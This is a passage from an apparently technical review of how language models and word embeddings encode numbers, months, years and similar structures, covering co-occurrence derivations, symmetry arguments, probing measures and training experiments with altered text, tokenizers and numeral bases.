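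Representational similarity analysis over a wide range would detect the logarithmic line, because the line accounts for the largest part of most distances. A circular probe would detect the last digit. A linear probe could also estimate a number's value quite well, because a short stretch of a logarithmic curve is nearly straight, as both Cacioli and AlQuabeh and colleagues point out. The probe can also correct much of the remaining curve by weighting thousands of dimensions.

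Digit circles are harder to distinguish from waves. The two are identical for the last digit but differ for the tens digit. A circle for the tens digit puts 40 and 49 at the same point and 39 a tenth of a turn away, whereas a wave of period 100 puts 39 next to 40 and moves steadily on to 49. The circle therefore represents the written digit, while the wave represents the number's value, though with a period that suits base ten. A probe can combine waves of several periods to approximate the steps between digits, so the probe accuracy Levy and Geva report is compatible with either code. They also acknowledge that models may use several redundant codes at once.

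Each candidate can therefore be right about part of the vectors. The measurements support a compressed magnitude line that numeral length doesn't fully explain, and a finer code that favours base ten. They don't show which parts a model uses, and Cacioli's intervention suggests that the layers with the clearest logarithmic geometry aren't the ones that matter most for comparing numbers.

### What a fair test of usage would need

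Most controls in these studies replace numbers with something else, such as random word pieces, letter strings or nouns. They show that models treat numbers differently from these substitutes, but not why. To test whether the way numbers are used in text explains the geometry, researchers would have to predict the distances between number vectors from a corpus alone, and include that prediction in the analysis alongside size and notation.

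A prediction from text statistics should use counts from the model's own training text or something close to it, since counts from books and web pages differ so much. Many models' training data isn't public, but the OLMo family's is, along with its vectors. Frequency alone would be too weak an alternative to arithmetic, so the prediction should also use the words and numbers that each number occurs with. It should treat "7" and "seven" separately, as the model does.

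Measurements should use numbers for which the candidate explanations predict different distances. In size, 99 is closer to 100 than to 101, but on a scale of log frequency in the British National Corpus, it is about 1.2 units from 100 and 0.3 units from 101. Pairs such as 199 and 200, which are adjacent but share no digits, help distinguish the effect of size from that of notation. Recent years help distinguish the effect of frequency from that of calendar order. A sample of multiples of ten would miss nearly all of these differences.

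Researchers would also need to account for noise in their usage estimates. They could count usage separately in two halves of the corpus and measure how well one set of counts predicts the other. That agreement limits how well any estimate of usage could predict the vectors.

A prediction of number geometry from co-occurrence counts would still partly reflect arithmetic and other proposed sources of that geometry, because they shape how people use numbers in text. Repeating the counts with equations, tables and dates removed in turn would show how much the fit depends on each. If the prediction still matched the model's geometry with all written sums removed, those sums couldn't be the source of the match.

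## Mathematical derivations of geometry from co-occurrence

Researchers have predicted the geometry of a model's vectors for months and years from a corpus alone. Karkada and colleagues count how often words occur near each other, derive the shape the vectors should have from those counts, and compare it with the vectors of trained models. Their derivation is the strongest case so far for tracing such geometry to usage statistics. But their explanation of why the counts have this form refers to the time of year.

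### The co-occurrence matrix

Raw counts mainly show which words are common. "The" appears near "March" more often than "April" does, but only because "the" appears near everything. Let P_i be the frequency of word i, and P_ij the frequency with which words i and j appear near each other. If words occurred independently, P_ij would equal P_i × P_j. Pointwise mutual information (PMI), a standard measure, is the logarithm of the ratio between the two. Karkada and colleagues use a close substitute:

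$$M^{\star}_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}\,(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)} \approx \log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j}.$$

| How often two words occur together | PMI | M* |
|---|---|---|
| Never | Minus infinity | −2 |
| Half as often as chance | −0.69 | −0.67 |
| As often as chance | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 times as often | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| 10 times as often | 2.30 | 1.64 |

M* and PMI nearly agree unless a pair is very unusual. M* is easier to work with because it stays between −2 and 2, whereas a model fitted to PMI would use too much of its capacity on pairs that rarely occur together.

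Karkada and colleagues computed M* for the 25,000 most common words in English Wikipedia, using 2.72 billion words of text. They counted pairs up to 16 words apart and gave closer pairs more weight.

### Why word vectors follow the eigenvectors

An eigenvector of M* is a list with one number for each word. If we replace each number with a weighted sum of the whole list, using that word's row of M* as the weights, we get the original list with every number multiplied by the same factor, the eigenvalue.

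A small example uses the four seasons and invented values of M*: 1 for a season with itself, 0.4 for neighbouring seasons and 0.1 for opposite ones. If we assign winter, spring, summer and autumn the numbers 1, 0, −1 and 0 and multiply this list by M*, winter's new number is 1 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.9 and spring's is 0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0. Summer's is −0.9 and autumn's is 0. Every number has been multiplied by 0.9, so the list is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.9. The list 0, 1, 0, −1 is another eigenvector with the same eigenvalue. Using the two lists as coordinates puts winter at (1, 0), spring at (0, 1), summer at (−1, 0) and autumn at (0, −1). The seasons lie on a circle in the right order, although the only input was how often their names occur together.

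Real word vectors follow the eigenvectors because of how training works. Word2vec, a program from 2013, learns one vector per word by making the vectors of words that occur together more alike and pushing random pairs apart. It measures likeness by the dot product, which multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, proved that a simplified version of this training amounts to choosing the vectors w that minimise

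$$\sum_{i,j} \left(w_i \cdot w_j - M^{\star}_{ij}\right)^2.$$

The vectors have far fewer dimensions than there are words, so they can't reproduce the whole matrix. With d dimensions, the best fit uses the d eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. Each of these eigenvectors, multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue, gives one coordinate of every word's vector.

The proof relies on a particular weighting of word pairs and an approximation that is accurate when dot products are small. In tests on 2 billion words of Wikipedia, the simplified program and word2vec learned very similar vectors. The proof doesn't cover large language models, which have many layers and learn to predict the next token.

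### The months circle

Karkada and colleagues assume that M* for two months depends only on how far apart they are in the year. January and March should then have the same value as June and August. They call this translation symmetry because moving both months by the same amount doesn't change M*.

The circle follows in a few steps. Number the months from 0 to 11, and write C(d) for the value of M* between months d steps apart. For some whole number k, give month j the number cos(2πkj/12). The weighted sum for month j is

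$$\sum_{d} C(d)\cos\frac{2\pi k (j+d)}{12} = \left[\sum_{d} C(d)\cos\frac{2\pi k d}{12}\right]\cos\frac{2\pi k j}{12},$$

where d takes all twelve positions round the ring. Expanding the cosine on the left also gives terms containing sines of 2πkd/12, but these cancel because d steps forward and d steps back have the same C and opposite sines. The bracket is the same for every month, so the list of cosines is an eigenvector and the bracket is its eigenvalue. The matching list of sines has the same eigenvalue. Each pair therefore places the months on a circle.

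When k is 1, the months go round the circle once a year. When k is 2, they go round twice, so January and July share a point. These waves are called harmonics. A plot of the first two principal components shows the calendar ring if the first harmonic has the largest eigenvalue, which happens when co-occurrence falls off steadily with distance.

Karkada and colleagues found that the fall is roughly exponential in Wikipedia. They place the year on a line from −1 to 1 with its ends joined, and let σ be the width of the fall, the distance over which co-occurrence drops by a factor of about 2.7. For a large set of evenly spaced words, the variance of the nth harmonic is proportional to

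$$a_n^2 = \frac{2\sigma}{1+\sigma^2\pi^2n^2}.$$

A width of 0.5 corresponds to three months. The ratio of the first harmonic's variance to the second's is then

$$\frac{a_1^2}{a_2^2} = \frac{1+4\times 0.25\,\pi^2}{1+0.25\,\pi^2} \approx \frac{10.87}{3.47} \approx 3.1.$$

The exact formula for a set of twelve words gives a ratio of about 2.9. In the large-set limit, the first harmonic holds about 54% of the total variance, so a flat plot of the circle leaves out nearly half the variance. In three dimensions, the second harmonic bends the circle into a saddle, which researchers have compared to a Pringles crisp. The ratio also depends on the width of the fall-off in co-occurrence, approaching 4 when the fall-off is very wide and 1 when it is very narrow. A corpus in which only adjacent months occurred together would therefore produce a much less obvious circle.

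### The open curve of years

Years don't wrap round, so 1700 isn't next to 2020. If co-occurrence again falls exponentially with distance, each component φ of the vectors has to satisfy

$$\int_{-1}^{1} e^{-|x-y|/\sigma}\,\varphi(y)\,dy = \lambda\,\varphi(x),$$

which is the weighted sum from before with an integral in place of the sum. Differentiating twice turns this into φ″ = −k²φ, whose solutions are sines and cosines, with eigenvalue λ = 2σ/(1 + σ²k²). Subtracting the average vector shifts the cosines by a constant but leaves them otherwise unchanged.

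A wave on a ring must complete a whole number of cycles, whereas on an open line the conditions at the two ends determine its wavelength. With a width of 0.5, the longest wave completes about 0.73 of a cycle between the first year and the last, and the next longest completes about 1.11. Plotting these two waves against each other produces an arch. Shorter waves add the ripples that researchers see in three dimensions.

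For the years 1700 to 2020 and this width, the longest wave peaks around 1970 and then declines. It has about the same value at 2020 as at 1920, so it doesn't put all the years in order. But a linear probe can combine several waves into a nearly straight line. Karkada and colleagues prove that the squared error of the best such probe shrinks at least as fast as 1/k, where k is the number of components it uses. A probe can therefore read years off the vectors even if the model doesn't store each year's value separately.

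### Comparison with trained vectors

The predictions closely match the shape of Karkada and colleagues' Wikipedia word vectors but usually get their overall size wrong. The simplest form of the theory assumes that M* has no negative eigenvalues, whereas about half of its actual eigenvalues are negative. The theory still correctly predicts the waves' relative sizes and their lengths.

Storan and colleagues measured how well the theory fits months on a smaller sample of Wikipedia. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, to compare each month's position on the first four components with its predicted position. The average was 0.96, and it fell to 0.35 when they shuffled the month names. The median step from one month to the next was 31° on the first circle and 66° on the second; the theory predicts 30° and 60°.

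Karkada and colleagues tested Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model from Google, with prompts such as "The month of the year is January". The model's representations of months formed the predicted circle, and those of years formed the predicted open curve. This is encouraging, but one small model is a narrow basis for claims about language models in general, and most of the evidence is in plots.

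One mismatch is "May", which is out of place among the Wikipedia vectors because it is also a verb. In Gemma, it moves into the circle of months over successive layers if the prompt makes clear that it is a month. Gemma reads years one digit at a time, and its vectors for 1735, 1835 and 1935 are similar, so its year vectors reflect the numeral system as well as distance in time. The curve of years in the Wikipedia vectors has kinks at the two world wars because Wikipedia has many articles about them.

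### Deleting the months' co-occurrences

If the circle came only from how often month names occur together, removing that information should destroy it. Karkada and colleagues set M* to zero for every pair of months, as if the months occurred together exactly as often as expected by chance. This changed 144 of the matrix's 625 million entries. They then computed 1,000-dimensional vectors for all 25,000 words.

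The months still formed a circle in the right order, and the similarities between their vectors closely matched the deleted co-occurrence values.

The circle survived because the vectors were compressed to 1,000 dimensions. Vectors with enough dimensions to fit the altered matrix perfectly would reproduce its zeros, and the circle would disappear. The best compressed fit instead keeps the patterns that many words share. The matrix still had the entries that link months with seasonal words such as "ski" and "beach", and these are enough to put the months in order.

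Karkada and colleagues formalise this with a hidden variable t, the time of year. Each seasonal word i has a peak time t_i, and its frequency at time t is

$$P(i \mid t) = P(i)\,\bigl[1 + g(t - t_i)\bigr],$$

where g is highest at the peak and averages zero over the year. If words occur independently of one another once the time of year is fixed, then averaging over a year of length T gives

$$P(i,j) = P(i)P(j)\,\bigl[1 + K(t_i - t_j)\bigr], \qquad K(\Delta) = \frac{1}{T}\int g(u)\,g(u+\Delta)\,du.$$

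Suppose g is a cosine of amplitude 0.6, so that a word is four times as common at its peak as at its low point. Two words with the same peak then occur together 18% more often than they would by chance, and two with opposite peaks 18% less often. The translation symmetry follows from the words' shared dependence on the season, so it is no longer a separate assumption.

The model also explains why the circle is robust. The eigenvalues of the seasonal patterns grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words, while deleting 144 entries has a limited effect regardless of vocabulary size.

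To check that seasonal words were responsible, Karkada and colleagues repeated the calculation with only the twelve months and ten seasonal words, again without the month–month entries. The circle returned, but it didn't with the number words from "one" to "seventeen", which have no season. This smaller test is less convincing than it looks, because the researchers chose the seasonal words by comparing them with month vectors in calendar order. The deletion from the full matrix involved no such selection.

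The same approach works for other hidden variables. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) earlier used hidden attributes with two values, such as male and female, to explain why the step from "man" to "woman" resembles the step from "king" to "queen".

### Other symmetries

In October 2026, Storan and colleagues extended the theory from lines and rings to any group of symmetries. A group is a set of rearrangements that one can combine and undo, such as the rotations of a ring or a sphere. If every rearrangement in the group leaves M* unchanged, the vectors consist of the group's irreducible representations, which are its basic patterns of variation. These are sines and cosines for a ring, and spherical harmonics (waves on the surface) for a sphere.

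A test of the theory on music used the 24 major and minor chords, one of each for every pitch class, in 371 chorales by Bach. Averaging over transpositions (moving both chords by the same interval) and inversions (which exchange major and minor) still accounted for 82% of the variation in M*. None of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords accounted for nearly as much. The two strongest components arranged the chords in the circle of fifths, with an average cosine similarity of 0.98 to the prediction. The same circle appeared in ChordBERT, a small neural network trained on chord sequences.

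The chords also show that usage determines which waves are strongest, since symmetry determines only which are possible. A ring of semitones has the same symmetry as the circle of fifths. On the semitone ring, a wave that goes round five times turns 150° per semitone, so a fifth, which is seven semitones, moves a chord by only 30° in the opposite direction. This wave therefore arranges the chords in the circle of fifths. It dominates because Bach often put chords a fifth apart close together.

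The third test concerned 188 stars and constellations. Berdnikov and Liokumovich had found that language models arrange them roughly on a sphere according to their positions in the sky. Storan and colleagues found the predicted sphere in Mistral Large 2, a 123-billion-parameter model, with an average cosine similarity of 0.92, compared with 0.12 for shuffled names. They also found the shorter waves the theory predicts, and the same order of waves in five of the seven models they examined.

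They then looked for the sphere in text. Four stargazing guides totaling 131,000 tokens produced a rough version, with a similarity of 0.55 compared with 0.22 for shuffled names. But the researchers had chosen these guides from 24 astronomy books because names of nearby objects occurred together in them, so some agreement was likely. In a general sample of Wikipedia 130 times as large, co-occurrence had almost no relation to position in the sky. If language models get the sphere from co-occurrence, they probably get it from a small part of their training text.

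### Usage alone, or a recovered variable

The derivation supports a deflationary reading, on which usage statistics are enough to explain the geometry and the vectors need not represent anything more. Word2vec never processes a sentence or answers a question. If it arranges the months in a circle because of word-pair counts, finding the same circle in a language model is weak evidence that the model represents time. Nava and Wyart (2026) draw a similar conclusion about categories in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*. Counts alone are enough for word vectors to separate animals from plants and then birds from fish, so a language model could show the same arrangement without a mechanism for handling categories.

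Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, applied the same reasoning to places and historical figures. Fixed word vectors, averaged over the words in a person's name, explained 42% to 57% of the variation in year of death, while Llama-2-7B explained 78%. Fixed vectors for people's Wikipedia articles, which avoid confusion between people with the same name, reached 80%, about level with Llama-2 on the same people. Llama-2 kept a clear advantage only in locating places. Neither kind of vector had any success in ordering people from the same century by year of death, as a timeline should. Barenholtz concludes only that successful decoding can't show that language models have models of the world, not that they lack them.

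On the opposite reading, something in the world gives the counts this form, and the model recovers it. Gurnee and Tegmark interpret their decoding results this way in *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), where they treat a model of space and time as a necessary part of a larger world model. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) suggests that vectors learned from co-occurrence may map onto the structure of the world in limited domains, because co-occurrence partly follows real relations, such as similarities between colours.

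The circle survived the deletion of the month–month entries, which supports this second view by ruling out the simplest deflationary account, that the circle only records how often months occur together. The pattern that remained was common to many words, and the obvious thing for "ski", "beach" and "December" to have in common is the time of year.

However, counts of "ski" near "December" are usage statistics too, and the hidden-variable formula doesn't show that the variable is in the world. Any ring-shaped co-occurrence pattern that isn't too strong and has no negative eigenvalues fits the formula for some choice of g, whatever produced the pattern. The variable could be the season itself or the season as English-language writers usually describe it. People ski in Chile in July, but if most of the text is about northern winters, the circle will put "ski" near December.

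The derivation therefore explains where the circle comes from but not what it represents. By Shea's standard, word2vec's circle represents usage if it represents anything, because training only rewards matching co-occurrence counts. A language model's circle could represent the seasons, but only if the model uses the circle, and showing that requires interventions. Barenholtz recommends testing items whose real date or location differs from what the surrounding words suggest. For months, one could ask the model about ski resorts in the southern hemisphere.

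### What carries over to plain numbers

Karkada and colleagues mention number lines as another example of an open line, like years, but they measured symmetry only for months and years. Some of the theory applies to numbers directly. If numbers have their own vectors and those vectors come from co-occurrence, they will follow the leading eigenvectors of M*, with or without symmetry.

Symmetry is more doubtful, because the link between two numbers probably depends on where they are on the number line. People say "two or three" much more readily than "92 or 93", even allowing for how rare 92 and 93 are. They are also likely to mention 50 with 100 more often than 49 with 99, although the distances are the same. The steep fall in frequency from small numbers to large ones doesn't violate symmetry, because M* already divides by how common each word is.

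Co-occurrence might depend on the ratio between numbers, so that 10 and 20 are as closely linked as 100 and 200. Numbers would then have translation symmetry on a logarithmic line. The exact formulas would no longer apply, because numbers are unevenly spaced on that line, but Karkada and colleagues still expect the strongest components to vary slowly from one end to the other, as they found for the American states, which are also unevenly spaced. This logarithmic spacing would fit the compressed number lines that Cacioli and others measured.

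Periods of 2, 5 and 10 need a separate explanation. If co-occurrence among the numbers from 0 to 999 fell exponentially with distance, with a width of 0.5, or 250 numbers, the formula for open lines would give a wave of period 10 less than a ten-thousandth of the variance of the longest wave. A smaller width would reduce the gap, but variance always declines as waves get shorter, so no width would make period 10 stand out from nearby periods. The ripples in the curve of years and the Fourier features of numbers therefore have different causes, although both consist of sines and cosines.

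Base ten could produce the missing periods. Suppose we add b to the entry in M* for every pair of numbers with the same last digit. If we treat N numbers as a ring, with N a multiple of ten, the eigenvalues for periods 10, 5, 10/3, 2.5 and 2 each rise by bN/10, and the only other eigenvalue that changes is that of the constant list. Round numbers produce the same five periods in a list of frequencies. But equal increases would place the numbers in ten equally distant groups, one for each last digit, not in a circle. For period 10 to dominate, numbers ending in 7 would also have to occur with numbers ending in 8 more often than with numbers ending in 2. A preference for round numbers would add links between 20, 30 and 50 but not between 23, 33 and 53, which breaks the ring's symmetry.

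The theory also implies that vectors suitable for addition could arise from text that contains no addition, which weakens an argument for the arithmetic view. Sines and cosines let a model add numbers by adding angles, so they look like a product of learning arithmetic. But the theory derives them from pairs of words that occur together, and a pair can't record a sum such as 7 + 8 = 15, which relates three numbers. Because the theory is limited to word pairs, it doesn't cover whether training on sums then strengthens or changes the vectors.

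Researchers could adapt the month deletion by removing all co-occurrences between numbers and checking whether other words restore their order, as "toddler", "teenager" and "pensioner" might for ages. The months shared a single hidden variable, but ages, prices and page numbers have different ones, so words that help to order ages may not help to order prices. If the order survived but the periods of 2, 5 and 10 did not, the order would have come at least partly from the quantities that the numbers describe, while the periods would depend on how people use numbers together.

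## Training experiments with altered text or arithmetic alone

In ordinary text, a number's frequency, the words around it and the sums it appears in all occur together, so researchers can't tell from a finished model which of them shaped its number embeddings. Fu and colleagues therefore trained models from scratch, removing one kind of information at a time, and checked which patterns still appeared in the embeddings. They also trained models on addition alone.

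The language models had about 300 million parameters, the values adjusted during training. They were trained on about 10 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web pages. They used Llama-3's tokenizer, so each integer from 0 to 999 had its own embedding. These models are far smaller than commercial ones, but retraining a large model for every change to the text would be very expensive.

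### Spikes and separable classes

A Fourier spike at period 10 means that the vectors rise and fall much more strongly with that period than with neighbouring ones. Residue classes are linearly separable if a linear probe can sort numbers by their remainder, which for division by ten is the last digit.

Guessing gets half the answers right for even and odd, but only a tenth for last digits. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this. For division by T,

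$$\kappa = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 1/T}{1 - 1/T},$$

so guessing scores 0% and a perfect probe scores 100%. A probe that gets 55% of last digits right has a κ of 50%.

Fu and colleagues prove an identity that relates spikes to classes. Let μ_r be the average vector of the numbers with remainder r, and μ the average of all N numbers, where N is a multiple of T. Then

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{r=0}^{T-1}\lVert \mu_r-\mu\rVert^2 \;=\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\ell=1}^{T-1}\lVert F(T/\ell)\rVert^2.$$

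For last digits, the right-hand side sums the power at periods 10, 5, 10/3, 2.5 and 2, together with their mirror images. The left-hand side measures how far apart the class averages are. If there is no power at these periods, all ten averages coincide. No linear probe can then separate the classes completely, because when all members of a class lie on one side of a straight boundary, their average does too.

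Fu and colleagues go further and state that no linear probe could then do better than chance, which isn't quite right. Suppose three even numbers lie at −1, −1 and 2 on a line, and three odd numbers all lie at 0. Both averages are 0, but a cut at −0.5 classifies five of the six correctly. Power at these periods is necessary for complete separation, but not for doing better than chance.

It isn't sufficient either, as a simple construction shows. Place each number from 0 to 999 on a line at

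$$e(n) = 5\,(n \bmod 10) + B\,\lfloor n/10 \rfloor,$$

where n mod 10 is the last digit and ⌊n/10⌋ is the number with its last digit removed. If B is 0.03, the numbers ending in 7 lie between 35 and 38 and those ending in 8 between 40 and 43, so a probe can separate all ten groups. If B is 21, the numbers ending in 7 stretch from 35 to 2,114 and those ending in 8 from 40 to 2,119. The averages of neighbouring groups are still 5 apart, so the power at period 10 is exactly the same, and it is still nearly six times the power at neighbouring periods. But a linear probe can only cut the line into ten stretches, and each long stretch contains every last digit. It can't get more than 10.9% of them right.

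### Removing information from the text

The researchers altered the training of a Transformer, the standard design for language models, in four ways. In one, they replaced every number token with a random one, drawn according to how common each number is in the whole collection, so 10 was still more common than 11 but could appear anywhere. In another, they replaced the numbers in each text with numbers from other documents, kept in their original order, so a recipe might contain the dates from a biography. Numbers that often follow one another still did, but they were unrelated to the surrounding words.

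The other two versions left the text unchanged but limited which tokens could influence one another. One cut each text midway between numbers, so that each piece contained only one, two or eight number tokens. The other cut it into windows of 2 to 64 tokens instead of the usual 1,024.

| Training condition | κ for last digits | Last digits right |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 85.4% | 87% |
| At most eight numbers together | 77.2% | 79% |
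| Windows of 64 tokens | 72.0% | 75% |
| At most two numbers together | 53.0% | 58% |
| Windows of 8 tokens | 51.7% | 57% |
| Windows of 4 tokens | 47.4% | 53% |
| One number at a time | 45.0% | 51% |
| Windows of 2 tokens | 40.6% | 47% |
| Numbers swapped between texts | 28.8% | 36% |
| Numbers redrawn by frequency | Chance | About 10% |

The spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 remained after all of these changes. They appear even in the raw counts of how often each number occurs, as expected from the preference for round numbers. Spikes alone are therefore not evidence that a model has learned anything about arithmetic.

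When the researchers kept only the frequency of each number, the probe separated the classes no better than chance. This rules out the narrowest usage explanation of the classes, that the vectors record only how common each number is. Cacioli's comparison with nouns counted against a similar explanation of the number line.

Part of the effect doesn't depend on written sums either. A sum relates three numbers, so a model that can process only one number at a time can't learn addition from written sums. Such a model still reached 45.0%, more than half the original score, so the words around a number must contain information about its last digit. Much of this information may come from the token just before the number, since windows of two tokens, in which a number follows at most one other token, gave 40.6%. For example, a dollar sign might make a final 9 more likely than the word "page" does,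 though the experiments don't show which words matter.

Most of the rest comes from letting numbers influence one another, which could happen through sums, but also through dates, lists, ranges and sports scores. Some "numbers" in these experiments are only parts of longer numerals. A year such as 1987 takes at least two tokens, so keeping number tokens apart also splits years. Fu and colleagues didn't test removing only equations, so their results don't establish how much written arithmetic contributes to the original score.

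Two of the finished models received further training on six-digit and nine-digit addition to test whether the classes are useful. The model trained on the original text learned much faster than the one trained on text whose numbers followed frequency alone. But the second model had also missed every other regularity in how people use numbers, such as their order in lists, so its slower progress doesn't show that separable classes made the difference.

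### The same text in different networks

Networks trained on the same text developed similar spikes but differed greatly in how well their number vectors separated into classes, which is not what we would expect if the vectors simply copied the statistics of text. The difference was clearest in the LSTM, a network that reads one token at a time and carries a running summary forward. It developed more power at period 10 than the Transformer, yet the probe stayed at chance. In the direction that best separated last digits, the spread between classes, relative to the spread within them, was about a hundred times smaller than in the Transformer.

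The LSTM's spectrum closely resembles the frequency list's, so its embeddings may contain little information about numbers beyond how common they are. Reducing the LSTM from twelve layers to four made no difference, but adding residual connections, which let each layer add to its input instead of replacing it, allowed it to learn separable classes. Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2, two newer designs that also keep a running summary, scored 77.8% and 76.7% for last digits.

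The optimizer, the rule that turns each error into a change to the model's parameters, also affected the result. The Transformer scored 85.4% with Muon and 72.1% with the more common AdamW. The text contained the same information in both cases, so the geometry also depends on how a network learns.

Fu and colleagues also computed two kinds of classical word embedding from the same 10 billion tokens. Word2vec scored 29.3% for last digits, and vectors based on PMI with negative values set to zero scored 27.1%. Karkada and colleagues' theory concerns embeddings of this kind, so word-pair counts produce some of the class structure. But the Transformer did considerably better even with one number at a time. It may use longer patterns that pair counts miss, or get more out of the same patterns.

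### Remainders that the last digit doesn't give

For the Transformer trained on the original text, κ was 96.1% for remainders on division by 2, 63.5% for 5, 34.9% for 4, and near zero for 3, 7 and 9. A probe that could only tell even numbers from odd ones would get half the remainders on division by 4 right, which gives a κ of 33.3%. So although Fu and colleagues describe the score for 4 as nontrivial, the model may have learned hardly anything about 4 beyond evenness, which the last digit already gives.

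A number's last digit determines its remainder on division by 5, so the probe for 5 could in principle do at least as well as the probe for 10, but it did worse. To succeed, it has to group numbers ending in 2 with numbers ending in 7, which are opposite each other on a circle of period 10. The vectors seem to group numbers by last digit more clearly than by remainder on division by 5, which favours the numeral system as the explanation over a purely arithmetical pattern.

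The results for larger models are more complicated. The table gives κ for the number embeddings of six released models. A negative κ means the probe did worse than guessing.

| Model | Parameters | By 3 | By 7 | By 9 | By 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | −3.5% | −9.4% | −6.9% | 99.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.3 billion | 34.3% | −7.1% | −2.9% | 99.8% |
| Mamba-2.8B | 2.8 billion | 99.4% | 5.7% | 30.6% | 99.9% |
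| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.2 billion | 73.7% | −10.1% | −1.1% | 99.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 8 billion | 99.8% | −10.2% | 10.5% | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 98.8% | 84.4% | 92.0% | 99.9% |

In base ten, a number and the sum of its digits leave the same remainder when divided by 3 or 9, so a model could use the digits as a shortcut. Base ten has no such shortcut for 7. The frequency of numbers in use doesn't obviously help either, since *The compositional nature of number concepts* found that divisibility by 7 makes no measurable difference to how often people use a number. Text about weeks might favour 7, 14 and 21, but it would hardly sort all the numbers up to 999. DeepSeek-V3's score for 7 is therefore the best sign in these measurements of structure that comes from arithmetic rather than base ten.

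But this result comes from a single model, which differs from the others in both training text and size. Size can't be the whole explanation, since Mamba-2.8B did much better on remainders modulo 3 than the slightly larger Llama-3.2-3B. Nobody has trained a model of this size with and without mathematical text to see which remainders appear.

### Training on sums alone

Fu and colleagues trained 300-million-parameter Transformers only on addition problems to find out what calculation contributes without ordinary text. They trained the models to predict the answers but not the numbers in the questions. They ran each experiment with two optimizers and two sets of random starting values.

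In nine-digit addition, the numbers had one to nine digits, so many took several tokens. All the runs developed sharp spikes and nearly perfect classes for 2, 5 and 10. In three-digit addition, every number and sum was below 1,000 and took a single token. These runs developed no common pattern, and the probes stayed near chance. A separate probe that projected the embeddings onto a circle got 84% of last digits right after nine-digit training and 11% after three-digit training.

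The tokenizer explains much of the difference. Take 412,847 + 305,356 = 718,203, with each number as two tokens:

| | First token | Second token |
|---|---|---|
| First number | 412 | 847 |
| Second number | 305 | 356 |
| Sum | 718 | 203 |

The second tokens add up to 1,203, but no single token stands for 1,203. The model has to produce 203 and carry 1 to the first token. In general, if a and b are the tokens in one position and g is the carry, either 0 or 1, the answer in that position is

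$$c = (a + b + g) \bmod 1000.$$

The model therefore adds on a ring of 1,000 numbers, where 999 comes just before 0. Waves fit this ring if they complete a whole number of cycles in 1,000 steps, as waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 do. The model also uses the same vectors to represent input numbers and to select its answer, so training it to produce correct answers directly shapes the embeddings.

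Sums of single-token numbers never wrap around, so every example is equally correct in ordinary addition, modulo 1,000 or modulo 1,111, and the task doesn't favor any of these. The model also has no access to the numbers' digits, so it learns only from order, size and sums, without base ten. This is the closest the experiments come to testing arithmetic structure alone, and periods 2, 5 and 10 don't appear.

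But the three-digit runs may reflect memorization more than arithmetic, because there are only about 500,000 such sums and training repeated each one roughly 1,000 times. With AdamW, one run eventually learned to add pairs that weren't in its training data, while another never did. The model in the successful run could add without base-ten classes in its embeddings, just as OLMo 2 32B apparently can add without clear waves.

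Another experiment kept the sums the same and changed only the tokenizer. A model trained on six-digit additions developed the base-ten classes when each token held up to three digits, but not when most numbers were single tokens. This comparison is better but still imperfect, because giving nearly every six-digit number its own token makes the vocabulary about a thousand times as large, so each token appears far less often in training.

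Chance can affect which pattern a network learns in *modular* addition as well as in ordinary addition. In modular addition, the model gives only the remainder of a sum after division by a fixed number, so the task itself arranges the numbers in a ring. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains how a network's random starting values determine which frequencies it adopts, meaning how fast the numbers go round its circles. The task may therefore lead a network to use circles without determining their frequencies.

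*FoNE* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2025) supplies the waves directly, replacing learned number embeddings with sines and cosines whose periods are powers of ten. On sums of six-digit decimals, a small model with these embeddings needed 6,400 examples to reach 99% accuracy, compared with 409,600 for ordinary embeddings. The method also gives every number a single token and predicts its digits separately, so the waves may not account for the whole gain. Zhou and colleagues argue that ordinary number embeddings mainly reflect how often numbers appear in text. That description fits the LSTM trained on web text, but not the Transformer.

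### Changing the base

Models learn the same classes from natural text as from nine-digit addition, so finding those classes in a trained model doesn't show whether they came from the words around numbers or from calculation. Both kinds of training also favour divisors of ten. If this preference comes from notation, it should change when the same numbers are written in another base.

Fu and colleagues trained models on six-digit addition in different bases. Base 10 produced perfect residue classes modulo 2, 5 and 10, while base 15 produced them modulo 3, 5 and 15. Addition is the same in both bases, so this is strong evidence that the classes depend on the numeral system.

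In base 16, the spikes appeared at arbitrary periods and the probes stayed at chance. The proposed explanation is that 10 and 15 are products of two numbers with no common factor. For example, a number's remainders on division by 2 and by 5 together determine its last digit in base 10, so a model can split the problem into two smaller ones. It can't do this with 16, which is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2. But base-16 sums also wrap round, so by the argument about tokens, some classes should appear there too. Testing more bases would help check the explanation. If it is right, bases 12 (3 × 4) and 14 (2 × 7) should produce classes, while bases 8 and 9 should not.

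In other arithmetic tasks, notation affects even a model's answers. Charton (2023), in *Learning the greatest common divisor*, trained small Transformers to find the largest number that divides two numbers. In base ten, the model learned common divisors that are products of 2s and 5s. If the right answer was 15, it gave 5, and if the right answer was 7, it gave 1. In base two, it gave 1 in both cases. Factors of the base are easy to check for because only the last few digits matter.

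Longer training could overcome the limits set by notation. In base 1,000, Charton found that a model made no visible progress for about 100 rounds of training, then learned to recognise 3 as a common divisor within a few rounds. The choice of training examples mattered more. The original training set contained all numbers up to a million equally often, so small ones were rare. In base ten, making the frequency of each number n proportional to 1/n raised the count of correct divisors up to 100 from 13 to 48. Ordinary text also uses small numbers more often, so its statistics might help a model learn arithmetic.

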